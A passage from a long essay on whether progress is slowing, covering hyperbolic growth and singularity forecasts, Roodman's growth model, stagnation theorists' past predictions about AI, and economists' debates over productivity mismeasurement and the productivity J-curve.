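Another problem is that, even within computing, the charts measure the price of calculations rather than what people learn from them. Chollet, in *The Singularity is not coming*, estimated that computers had become a million times faster since 1960 while knowledge of computer science had grown only a few times broader. His "few times" is a judgement that nobody can check, but it shows how much the apparent rate of progress depends on the unit chosen.

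### Growth that points to a date

The claim about a date depends on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles in a fixed time. Pedersen explains in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* that such a quantity becomes enormous but never infinite. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite number of years.

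Scott Alexander gives a simple example in *1960* (2019), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. The world starts with 100 million people in the year 1, and its population doubles after 1,000 years, then after another 500, then 250, and so on. The last column below adds exponential growth for comparison, and the last row extends both versions to the tenth doubling.

| Year | Each doubling takes half as long (millions) | Every doubling takes 1,000 years (millions) |
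|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1500 | 400 | 283 |
| 1750 | 800 | 336 |
| 1875 | 1,600 | 367 |
| 1998 | 102,400 | 399 |

The doubling times add up to 2,000 years (1,000 + 500 + 250 + …), so the population in the middle column becomes infinite around the year 2000.

In symbols, exponential growth follows dN/dt = aN. The simplest hyperbolic growth follows dN/dt = aN², which has the solution

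N = 1 / (a × (T − t))

where T is the date at which N becomes infinite. The growth rate at any moment is 1 divided by the number of years left. With 100 years to go it is 1% a year, and with 20 years to go it is 5%.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the human population. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they used 24 estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, and that the best fit was almost exactly the N² equation. The fit put the date T near the end of 2026. The team chose Friday 13 November mostly as a joke, but *Time* reported the "earnest and scholarly equations" seriously.

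The usual explanation for such a curve is a feedback loop between people and ideas. More people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming make it possible to feed more people. The loop broke when richer families chose to have fewer children. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1% a year.

Alexander writes that population left the curve in 1961, which is too early. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway from the article to doomsday, there were still more people than the curve predicted. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the curve required only 1.7%. Growth fell below the required rate in the 1970s, and by 1994 it was about half the required 3%. But the population was so far above the curve in the 1970s that it took another two decades to fall below it.

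### The singularity "cancelled" in 1960

Alexander's essay applies the same idea to economic output. He calls the essay very speculative and credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with most of its good ideas. His main chart shows how long the world economy took to double throughout history. The doubling time shrank for thousands of years along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century. An economist in ancient Egypt or medieval Burgundy with the right data could have predicted roughly the same date. Alexander says the singularity was "cancelled" around 1960, when the doubling time stopped shrinking.

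He blames the change in family size. Before the twentieth century, extra output fed extra people, some of whom made discoveries. Afterwards it went into higher living standards and machines, and "tractors can't invent things". On this view, a level growth rate is what one should expect from a population that no longer grows hyperbolically.

Alexander also says that Kurzweil took the infinity at the end of the line very seriously, but Kurzweil had written that growth rates would stay finite. Population doesn't explain the American slowdown very well either. Hours of work in the United States grew faster between 1970 and 2006 than in the half-century before, but productivity growth fell. Alexander allows for this in part, noting that a rising share of people became researchers while discoveries became harder to make, so technology need not follow population closely.

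Growth stopped accelerating in the richest countries long before 1970. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that output per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. World output kept accelerating for longer, partly because population growth was still accelerating. The argument against a singularity at a finite date therefore doesn't depend on Gordon being right about the years since 1970, because 150 years of steady growth already doesn't fit a curve on which growth keeps speeding up.

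### Roodman's model

A single smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), accounts for them as random shocks. Roodman estimated world output from 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on about $400 a year each, to 2019. He then fitted an equation in which larger economies tend to grow faster but the shocks raise or lower growth.

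Roodman ran the model forward 10,000 times from 2019. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but the probability that output never becomes infinite was only 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes that the equation is right, which is in doubt.

He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given year and checking its forecast for the next point. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above 90% of the simulated paths, because the model could not predict the industrial revolution from earlier data. All four points since 1990 were low relative to the forecasts. World growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history implies, and this slowdown is visible even in the model that predicts a date for the singularity.

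Roodman defends the equation by arguing that ordinary growth theory leads to something similar. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produces one unit of output, and invests in proportion to its output. Better technology multiplies the output of the other inputs. The first two steps in the right-hand column below come from his example, and the rest follow by the same rule.

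| Generation | Output if technology stays fixed | Output if investment also improves technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

Output doubles at each step if technology is fixed, but grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49 if investment improves technology too. Solow avoided this result by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate whatever the economy does. Roodman finds it implausible that a richer society would do no more research than a poor one. He adds that growth can explode even if ideas become harder to find, as long as the resources for finding them grow fast enough.

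Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman treats the model's prediction that it will as a sign that the model fails beyond a certain point. The time new inventions take to spread is enough to rule out infinite growth, but not very fast growth. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in the model rose sharply and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and he names AI as the most likely route to another burst of growth. This is a much weaker claim than predicting a date for the singularity, and the slow growth since 1970 doesn't refute it.

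Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* how steady growth since about 1880 fits with the earlier acceleration. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, a population that grows at a constant rate can only keep economic growth steady. If higher output also produces more people, population growth speeds up, and so does economic growth. The acceleration stopped when higher output no longer produced more people.

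Alexander thinks AI could restore hyperbolic growth, because a company that can turn money into AI researchers no longer has to wait for children to grow up. When a reader suggested that AI would help human scientists long before replacing them, Alexander agreed but doubted that such help would be enough. If one AI assistant doubles a scientist's output, a second one will not triple it. Hyperbolic growth requires AI that does research by itself, so that twice the money buys roughly twice the research.

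This keeps the idea of explosive growth but gives up the predicted date. Alexander's straight line pointed to the early twenty-first century because population kept growing faster. Once AI has to take over from population, the timing depends on when somebody builds suitable AI, which can't be inferred from the growth trend since the Stone Age.

### An explosion without earlier acceleration

An intelligence explosion doesn't depend on any of these historical curves. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson online about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a scenario they nicknamed "foom". The debate, collected in a book, is largely about what would happen once AI can do the work of AI researchers. People did that work from 1970 to 2010, so slow growth in those years is not direct evidence of what machines would achieve.

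But this reply rules out the most persuasive evidence that singularity believers had. Kurzweil had a century of data, and von Foerster had two thousand years. If the past rate of progress is irrelevant, it can't also be proof that the explosion is coming. The case then has to rest on evidence from AI research that AI can do that research, and that each improvement makes the next one easier to reach.

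Stagnation still matters despite this reply, but how much depends on its cause. If customers were spending too little, as Summers thought, the slowdown has no bearing on whether a machine can improve its own software. If Thiel is right about fear and regulation, AI could improve quickly inside computing but face the same obstacles as everyone else in building a reactor or testing a drug. The explanation that most challenges the idea of an intelligence explosion is that discoveries are getting harder to make. AI systems doing research would face harder problems too, and could keep accelerating only if their abilities grew faster than the difficulty.

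A slowdown in computing would also matter more than one in the economy as a whole. In 2007 Thiel told Reason that if Moore's law stopped the next day, hopes for AI might be "deferred by centuries". He probably exaggerated, since better software can make up for some of the lost hardware progress, but he was right to look at computing. Fifty years of slower flights and more expensive oil are weak evidence about whether AI can improve itself, whereas a long halt in the progress of chips and algorithms could keep it from ever becoming able to try.

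## What stagnation theorists said about AI before 2022

In the 2010s, people who expected growth to recover often cited AI as the reason. Gordon, Cowen and Thiel agreed that progress had slowed but expected very different things from AI. Gordon thought it would change little, while Cowen expected it to change a great deal, with very unequal rewards. Thiel was interested at first and became more doubtful as others grew excited.

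Some of the stagnation theorists' claims about AI were about what machines could do, while others were about how soon firms would use them and how they would affect the economy. A theorist who was wrong about the machines' abilities could still be right about growth. A driverless lorry could pass every test and still be rare on the roads twenty years later, and a country full of driverless lorries might be only slightly richer.

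### Gordon's search for robots

In his 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon repeated the doubts he had raised in 2014 about small robots, big data and driverless vehicles. In 2018 he predicted that the impact of robots and AI over the next 25 years would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

Gordon gave a rough measure of the vague term "revolutionary". Mokyr had predicted that technology might soon change life as much as it had in the 150 years since the American Civil War. Output per hour had grown by roughly 2% a year over that period, or about nineteenfold in total. Gordon calculated that it would have to grow by 6% a year to achieve the same change in the next 50 years.

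Gordon expected far less because machines were replacing workers slowly, and only in a minority of industries. Factories had used robots since 1961, and by the 1990s robots were welding and painting cars, but few had spread beyond factories and warehouses. Gordon looked for robots in shops, restaurants, hotels and hospitals, a game he called "find the robot", and had not yet found one. In a contest that the Pentagon's research agency held in 2015, robots had to complete a set of tasks that included walking up steps, turning a valve and using a power drill. A person would have needed ten minutes at most, but the winning robot took 45. Driverless vehicles had trouble with snow and unmarked country roads. Even a lorry that drove itself would replace only part of a delivery driver's job, because somebody would still have to carry the parcel to the door.

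Software was further ahead. Gordon noted that AI had already replaced most travel agents, was taking over young lawyers' searches for precedents, and was helping radiologists without replacing them. He also counted Amazon's book recommendations as AI, and so concluded that AI had been replacing workers for at least two decades without any sudden jump in productivity. This argument works only if later AI resembles early AI. The modest effect of book recommendations is poor evidence about the effect of a program that can write software, even if both are AI.

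### Cowen's intelligent machines

Cowen published *Average Is Over* in 2013, two years after *The Great Stagnation*. He expected intelligent machines to reshape work and to reward people whose skills complemented the computer's. He thought perhaps 10% to 15% of Americans would become very well off, while wages for many of the rest would stagnate or fall. His model was chess played by teams of people and programs, an example Brynjolfsson and McAfee also liked. The best human partners knew when to trust the program, and they were not always the best chess players.

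Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* and *Average Is Over* can be reconciled. *The Great Stagnation* argued that the next major discoveries were delayed, not over, and by 2013, when *Average Is Over* appeared, Cowen thought machine intelligence would be one of them. But if machines enrich only a minority, median income, his main evidence of the slowdown, can stay flat even after innovation has recovered.

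### Thiel's case that computers complement people

Thiel's theory of bits and atoms gave him a reason to expect fast progress in AI, and he argued along those lines in a 2012 Stanford course. According to Blake Masters's *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel's CS183* (2012), he told students that a new drug took ten years and $1.3 billion to develop, whereas anyone could work on AI in a basement without a regulator interfering. Many people had also given up on AI after decades of broken promises, which Thiel, who likes unpopular ideas, counted as an advantage.

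He asked whether those broken promises meant that AI was too hard, and compared the problem to waiting for luggage at an airport. With each minute your bag becomes more likely to appear, until you have waited so long that it is probably lost. Eric Jonas, who ran an AI start-up, answered that human beings prove that general intelligence is possible. Scott Brown, the co-founder of another, said that the same reasoning would have ruled out aeroplanes in 1900. These are good replies to the claim that AI is impossible, but they don't help predict when it will arrive.

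Thiel also asked whether AI would replace people or trade with them. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade if each specializes in what it does relatively well, even when one is better at everything. Thiel thought the same could hold for people and computers. He conceded that it might not if AI became 3,000 times better than people at everything, since people don't trade with monkeys or mice.

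Ricardo's argument depends on relative productivity. Suppose a computer is 3,000 times as productive as a person at sorting data but only 30 times as productive at making judgements. Total output then rises if people concentrate on judgement, but they may earn very little from it. If an hour of computing costs $3 and does 30 hours of judgement work, nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour for the same work. Thiel's hopeful view therefore requires computers to be bad at judgement or expensive, as well as different from people.

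In *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters, Peter Thiel argued that people can form plans and make decisions in complicated situations, while computers process data efficiently but struggle with judgements that any human would find simple (quoted in Manning's *Do What Computers Can't*, 2014). His example was a Google supercomputer with 16,000 processors that learned to recognise cats in 2012 from 10 million still images from YouTube. It was right only 75% of the time, whereas an average four-year-old makes no mistakes at this task. Thiel concluded that people and computers were "categorically different". Notes on the book at sive.rs record the business lesson that computers can find patterns people miss, but only a human analyst can turn them into something to act on.

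Thiel had learned this at PayPal, which was losing more than $10 million a month to credit card fraud. When his engineers wrote software to catch the thieves, the thieves changed their tactics within an hour or two. PayPal then had the software flag the most suspicious payments and let people make the final decision. Thiel told this story in an article that Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate* (2014) quotes at length. DeLong replied there that people who work with computers may become hugely productive without being well paid, because their pay depends on what everyone else could earn elsewhere. Manchester's factory workers of the 1840s were the most productive the world had seen, but their wages depended on what they could have earned in the potato fields of Ireland.

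By 2015 both general opinion about AI and Thiel's own had changed. He told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that AI "feels slightly overhyped" and complained of an "extreme consensus that AI is just around the corner". People always gave him the same example, self-driving cars, which he thought might replace at most 1% of the workforce. In 2016, on Conversations with Bill Kristol, he put the figure at perhaps 1.5% or 2% and guessed that the cars might raise GDP by 5%. Spread over a decade, that would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, roughly a quarter of the difference between productivity growth before 1970 and after 2006. He also saw the AI boom as a symptom of stagnation, since people who hope a machine will solve their problems may have stopped believing they can solve them themselves.

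Thiel had liked AI when investors were ignoring it and doubted it when they were excited. Other people's enthusiasm is weak evidence about a technology, though going against it may be a good habit for an investor. In November 2021, according to Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider*, he was more concerned about "dumb" surveillance AI than about machines that think like people. But in 2024 he told Cowen on *Conversations with Tyler* that apocalyptic fears about AI deserved to be taken seriously.

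### How the claims have aged

| Statement | Kind of claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers struggle with judgements that are simple for any human (Thiel, 2014) | Capability | Wrong about images; too vague about other work |
| Only a human analyst can produce insights to act on (Thiel, 2014) | Capability | Wrong |
| Translation based on meaning is "very far away" (Thiel, 2016) | Capability | Wrong about translation; "meaning" is too vague |
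| Robots are not yet adept at many routine human tasks (Gordon, 2018) | Capability | Right when he wrote; less so now |
| AI "feels slightly overhyped" (Thiel, 2015) | Unclear | Too vague |
| Machines will replace workers gradually (Gordon, 2018) | Adoption | Open until about 2043 |
| Driverless cars might add 5% to GDP (Thiel, 2016) | Economic effect | Untested, because the cars are still few |
| People who work well with machines will gain most (Cowen, 2013) | Economic effect | Too loosely stated to settle |

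Thiel mistook a large gap in performance between people and computers for a permanent difference in kind, and his examples of what computers could not do became outdated fastest. Five months after *Zero to One* came out, researchers at Microsoft reported a program that made fewer errors than a trained person on a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2016 he rightly told Kristol that Google's translator relied on phrases that people had already translated, but Google began replacing that system with a neural network the same year, and machines now translate fluently. By late 2026 people were no longer the only ones who formed plans. AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

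He told Kristol that hardware was perhaps not the obstacle to AI, because the mind might run on a fairly simple algorithm that computers of the 1970s or 1980s could have handled. He was half right, since the systems that eventually worked do use fairly simple algorithms, but training them took far more computing power than anyone had in the 1980s.

Thiel was less accurate about when AI would advance. *Back to the Future* (2015), a lecture abstract from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes the replacement of humanity by AI as a "very long term" nightmare that distracts people from the next twenty years. Chatbots that could hold a conversation on almost any subject arrived less than eight years later. According to Shortform's *Humans and Technology*, a summary of *Zero to One*, Thiel thought that AI able to outdo people at everything was not worth worrying about in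 the twenty-first century. No such system exists yet, but few people would now dismiss the possibility for the rest of the century. In a talk about the book, transcribed in *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, he said general AI was unlikely "any time soon", but he gave no date, so that prediction can't be tested.

Gordon was more careful. Most of his statements about capability described the machines of his own day, so later progress cannot refute them, but they also give little support to a forecast for 2043. Mercedes-Benz has since tested humanoid robots in its plants, but car factories have used robots for decades, so this is not yet the spread to shops and hospitals that Gordon was looking for. Radiology has developed much as Gordon described, with AI helping radiologists rather than replacing them. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Gommers and colleagues reported in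 The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it.

Cowen's general expectation that intelligent machines would matter has held up well, but his chess example has not. Chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. If other work follows the same path, skill in working with machines may be valuable for only a few years.

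### The optimists' forecasts

The optimists expected driverless cars too soon. Brynjolfsson had predicted large numbers of them by 2020, and in April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, Google's sister company, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so engineers have solved much of the problem, but years late and only in certain places. Gordon's doubts about snow and country roads proved more accurate for the 2010s than either forecast.

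In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne made the best-known forecast about jobs. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations that computers could probably take over, perhaps within a decade or two, and they put the probability for retail sales at 92%. Gordon described this as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear within 20 years, including 92% of those in retail sales, and replied that the economy had created 10.1 million jobs in the four years since. Job growth refutes the prediction as Gordon described it, but Frey and Osborne's claim was about what computers could do. That claim is hard to test because few firms try to automate a whole occupation, and most jobs mix tasks that computers do well with tasks they do badly.

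Musk was also more worried than Thiel about AI. A commenter on *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* put Musk's time frame for "an issue" with AI at five to seven years, which would have ended by about 2022. No catastrophe happened in that time, but "an issue" is as hard to check as Thiel's "any time soon".

In an undated remark in Ngo and Nixon's collection, Thiel says that he doesn't "see the automation happening at all", because if it were happening it would show up in the productivity numbers. This was a reasonable argument against people who believed that robots were already taking most jobs. But productivity is a poor measure of what machines can do, because machines don't affect it until firms use them.

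## Was progress mismeasured or only delayed?

Thiel's argument from the productivity numbers works only if the numbers are accurate and new technology raises productivity quickly. Some optimists replied that statisticians were missing much of what the internet produced, so productivity growth had slowed less than it seemed. Others accepted the figures but thought firms had not yet learned to use their new technology.

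### How output can escape GDP

GDP counts goods and services at the prices people pay for them. Nobody pays to search Google or read Facebook, so national accountants treat both companies as sellers of advertising and count none of the services they provide to users as household consumption. Free apps can even lower GDP by replacing paper maps and international phone calls, if people don't spend the money they save on something else.

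Output statistics can also miss improvements in quality. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing what customers spend by a price index. Suppose firms spend $100 million on computers this year and again next year, at the same price per machine, but next year's machines are 25% more powerful. A good index would fall by a fifth, and real output would rise by 25%. An index that tracked only the price per machine would stay the same, and real output would appear not to grow. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) found that after 2010 the official index for personal computers moved almost exactly with their average selling price, as if PCs had stopped improving.

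Errors like these predate the slowdown. Video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by some 80%. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, set up to review the index, estimated the error from missed improvements in new goods at half a percentage point a year or more. A constant error would not make growth appear to slow. If statisticians always miss half a point, they record growth of 3.3% as 2.8% and growth of 1.8% as 1.3%, and the fall is 1.5 points either way. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the errors grew after 2004.

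For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, unmeasured gains must have grown enormously, as Syverson (2016) calculated in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. Productivity growth across the whole economy was about 0.324 percentage points a quarter lower after 2004 than in the decade before. Over the 43 quarters to autumn 2015, that shortfall compounds to 15% of GDP (1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15), or $2.7 trillion a year, about $8,400 for every American. In the published article, Syverson (2017) put the missing output at $3 trillion or more.

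### Correcting the price indexes

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf recalculated productivity growth with better price indexes. They began with computers and communications equipment, for which other economists had built detailed indexes. They then made more speculative corrections for software and for specialised equipment such as medical scanners. Finally, they added intangible investment that the official accounts leave out, such as spending on training, branding and reorganisation. The table applies their corrections to growth in output per hour in the American business sector, in percent a year.

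| | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Computers and communications corrected | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| Software and specialised equipment also corrected | 3.64 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Uncounted intangible investment also added | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods, but they raise it more in the earlier one, so the slowdown gets larger. The error in computer prices grew from 8 percentage points a year to 12, but by then Americans were importing most of their computers. Domestic production of computer and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. An 8-point error in 2.9% of output understates total growth by about 0.23 points, while a 12-point error in 0.5% understates it by only 0.06.

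The slowdown in TFP growth hardly changes, going from 1.33 points to 1.37, because a better computer adds to the capital of the firm that buys it as well as to the output of the firm that makes it. Byrne and colleagues also made rough allowances for faster internet connections, online shopping, fracking and misjudged import prices. Together these narrow the gap between the periods by about 0.2 points, leaving the slowdown in output per hour slightly larger than the official one and the slowdown in TFP slightly smaller.

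The corrected prices also count against Kurzweil's view that progress is accelerating. They show computers getting cheaper very quickly, but the rate rose from 19% a year in 1978–1995 to 27% in 1995–2004 and then fell back to 19% in the following decade.

This evidence does not settle what happened in the 1970s. The economist Zvi Griliches pointed out that the slowdown after 1973 was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure. But after 2004, growth also fell in retailing, wholesaling and most of manufacturing, which statisticians measure comparatively well. So mismeasurement is a more plausible explanation for the early part of Cowen's plateau than for the later part.

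### Syverson's four tests

If official statistics were missing the value of digital goods, measured productivity growth should have slowed most in the countries that use or produce the most of them. Syverson found that growth in output per hour had slowed in 29 of 30 rich countries (Spain was the exception), from an average of 2.6% a year to 1.4%. The size of the slowdown had no clear relation to the share of households with broadband or to the size of a country's digital industries. The test is imprecise, though, because it covers only about 25 countries. Within the margin of error, a country with broadband in 30 percentage points more of its households could have had a slowdown half a percentage point larger.

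Syverson then looked at the internet's consumer surplus, the difference between what users would be willing to pay for it and what they do pay. Most estimates come from the demand for broadband, since people need a connection to use the free services. Updated to 2015, these range from $17 billion to $132 billion a year. The largest estimate by far also counts people's time. Syverson valued 10.8 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, added disposable income, and took 3% of the total as the benefit of the internet, or about $3,850 a person. For the people who had gained broadband since 2004, that came to $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

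The digital industries are also too small to account for the missing $2.7 trillion of output. By Syverson's broad definition, which includes telecoms, films and publishing, their real output grew by 64% between 2004 and 2015. It would have had to grow nearly fivefold to include the missing amount. Cowen, whose own thesis depends on the slowdown being real, made the same comparison in a newspaper column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016). Digital industries were about 7.7% of GDP in 2004, and the missing output was about 15%.

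Syverson's last test uses the fact that every dollar spent on output is also a dollar of somebody's income. If firms were paying people to make products and then giving the products away, national income should exceed national output. It did, by about 0.4% of GDP a year on average after 2004. But the gap had opened in 1998, when productivity was growing quickly, and wages' share of income fell while profits' share rose.

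Syverson did not think any of these tests was decisive alone, but he concluded that much of the slowdown, and probably most of it, was real. The comparison of sizes is the most persuasive test because, even with assumptions that favor mismeasurement, more than two-thirds of the gap remains unexplained. Mismeasurement could still be substantial. If the highest estimate is right, productivity growth slowed by about one percentage point after 2004 instead of one and a half.

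### Benefits that GDP leaves out by design

Byrne and colleagues accept that free services have made people better off, but they object to counting the benefit as output. When a parent buys a football and uses free time to play with the children, GDP counts the ball but not the time spent playing. Similarly, it counts the phone and the broadband bill but not the evening spent watching YouTube. An invention can therefore benefit people a great deal without raising output per hour.

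This is the best surviving version of the mismeasurement argument, and it weakens Thiel's inference from small income gains to slow progress. How much of the slowdown it offsets is less clear. Brynjolfsson and the economist Joo Hee Oh estimated that free digital services brought extra benefits equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of business output growth a year, a sixth of the fall in productivity growth. In *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) cite later work showing that people had come to value search engines and social networks more, and call the gains a "meaningful component" of the missing output but not all of it.

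They also concede that radio, television, antibiotics and vaccines brought large benefits that GDP missed. Growth before 1970 was therefore also higher than measured, so a defender of recent progress has to show that the uncounted part has grown. Governments also can't tax uncounted benefits, such as the enjoyment of an evening on YouTube, to pay for pensions, and how to fund pensions was a large part of Gordon's worry about slow growth.

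### Why electricity and computers took so long

In 1987 Solow, who had invented growth accounting thirty years earlier, remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this Solow's paradox. Eight years later productivity growth rose sharply, in large part because firms were using computers.

Syverson, who had rejected the mismeasurement explanation, joined Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock in arguing that the same thing was happening again. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), which they first presented in 2017, gives two reasons why a general-purpose technology, which spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions, raises productivity only after a delay.

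New technology can take time to raise productivity, partly because firms need time to buy enough of it. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the integrated circuit was invented. Ten years earlier, the share had been half that. Electricity also spread slowly. At least half of American factories had no electric power until 1919, about thirty years after the modern form of alternating current became available.

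Gains from new technology are also delayed because firms have to change how they work. Early electric factories only replaced their central power source. The larger gains came when managers gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build assembly lines. Firms that install large planning software typically spend several times as much on redesigning their operations and training staff as on the hardware and software. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity gains from a firm's computer spending peaked after about seven years. Online shops needed warehouses, delivery networks and willing customers. Their share of American retail sales was 0.2% in 1999 and still only approaching 10% two decades later.

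### The argument about AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought AI would be the next such technology. The error rate of programs that label photographs had fallen from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016, and the same methods worked on speech and medical images. Even a single application could matter. If driverless vehicles cut the number of drivers in American private industry from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, 120 million workers could produce what 122 million had produced. Output per worker would rise by 1.7%, or about 0.17 points a year over a decade.

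They also criticized projections that slow growth would continue. Since 1948, productivity growth in one decade has explained less than 1% of the variation in the next. Growth had also come in waves before. It was slow for about 25 years in the age of electricity and the petrol engine, fast from 1915 to 1924, slow until 1932, and then 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. The computer age had so far followed a similar path, with fast growth in the decade from 1995 and slow growth in the decade after.

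If past growth doesn't help predict future growth, it is fair to doubt Gordon's projection of slow growth for decades ahead, but also any revival predicted from the past. The evidence is limited, since the postwar record contains only six or seven separate decades, and the comparison with electricity provides only one precedent for a revival.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can distort the statistics as well as delay the gains. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. It adopts an AI system, whose price we can ignore. For two years, ten workers stop making goods and redesign the firm's procedures. Their work is worth $1 million a year, but statisticians do not count it as output because the firm doesn't sell it. Each year of redesign adds $200,000 to annual sales from the following year on. The workforce stays the same, so output and output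 per worker grow at the same rate.

| Year | Goods sold ($m) | Redesign, uncounted ($m) | Total ($m) | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | −10.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 10.2 | +2.2% | +2.0% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0 | 10.4 | +13.0% | +2.0% |

Measured productivity falls and then leaps, while true productivity edges up. By year 3 the two agree that output has risen by 4%. Growth accounting would credit that gain to TFP, although it is really the return on $2 million of investment that nobody recorded. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors called this the productivity J-curve, an analogy that Summers had suggested. In their equation for the whole economy:

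measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (hidden capital's share × its growth) − (hidden investment's share × its growth)

The shares are the income from the hidden capital and the value of the hidden investment, each as a fraction of output. When a technology is new, investment in it grows very fast, so the last term dominates and the statistics understate progress. Once that investment levels off, the accumulated capital is still growing, so the statistics overstate progress.

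Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising, as year 2 of the example shows. To lower growth by one percentage point a year between 2004 and 2017, hidden investment would have had to rise by an amount equal to about 13% of output, roughly what American firms spend on all the buildings, equipment and software that the statistics count.

The productivity J-curve may be real, but it explains little of why growth slowed. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) calculated that counting the hidden investment tied to computing and research would put the level of total factor productivity (TFP) 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. That would account for only a quarter of the slowdown in TFP growth even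 if growth before 2004 had been measured correctly, and the 11.3% gap shows that it had been understated by a good deal. For AI, the effects were "small but growing".

### What would count against the delay argument

Firms reorganising around AI also cannot have held back American productivity in 2005, because most investment in AI came later. Investors worldwide put $589 million into private AI companies in 2012 and about $5 billion in 2016. A constant delay cannot explain a slowdown by itself, since it only moves the gains to a later date. If inventions always take 25 years to pay off, slow growth in the 2010s reflects what people invented around 1990. Either those inventions were weaker, or firms had become slower to use them.

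Gordon has a simpler explanation for the same slowdown. He argues that the digital revolution had matured and that no second wave is coming. Byrne and colleagues are inclined to agree that it had matured. They write that by the mid-2000s firms had already used computers to reorganise the supply chain from factory to shop, and had made the easy savings in stock, waste and staff.

The delay explanation can be tested only by waiting, and a delay of unstated length is compatible with any result. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson say that optimists will have to change their minds if productivity growth "never escapes its current doldrums", but they give no date. Five years after they first made the argument, Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, was still describing a slowdown of more than 15 years in 27 of 32 rich countries. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock admit that hopes for technologies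 in their infancy are "difficult to falsify" for the next few decades, but reply that such delays have been normal in the past. Brynjolfsson also accepted a deadline of sorts in his bet with Gordon about the 2020s.

The historical cases suggest a limit of about thirty years, but the date this implies depends on the starting point. If the period began with the spread of the web in the mid-1990s, the second wave is due now, and some economists think AI has begun to produce it. If it began with the advances in image recognition around 2012, the second wave could arrive as late as 2042.

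Individual firms offer a much quicker test than national figures. If AI behaves like earlier computing, firms that adopted it early and reorganised around it should outperform similar firms within about seven years. If those firms have spent heavily on reorganisation and still show no gain after a decade, the delay argument will have failed.

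## Measuring whether ideas are getting harder to find

The delay argument is about how long firms take to use an invention, while the "nature" explanation of stagnation, which Thiel attributed to Cowen, is about how much work it takes to come up with one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tried to measure that work in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and concluded that nearly every field they examined needed far more research than before to keep improving at the same rate. The final version, Bloom and colleagues (2020), appeared in the American Economic Review.

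They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

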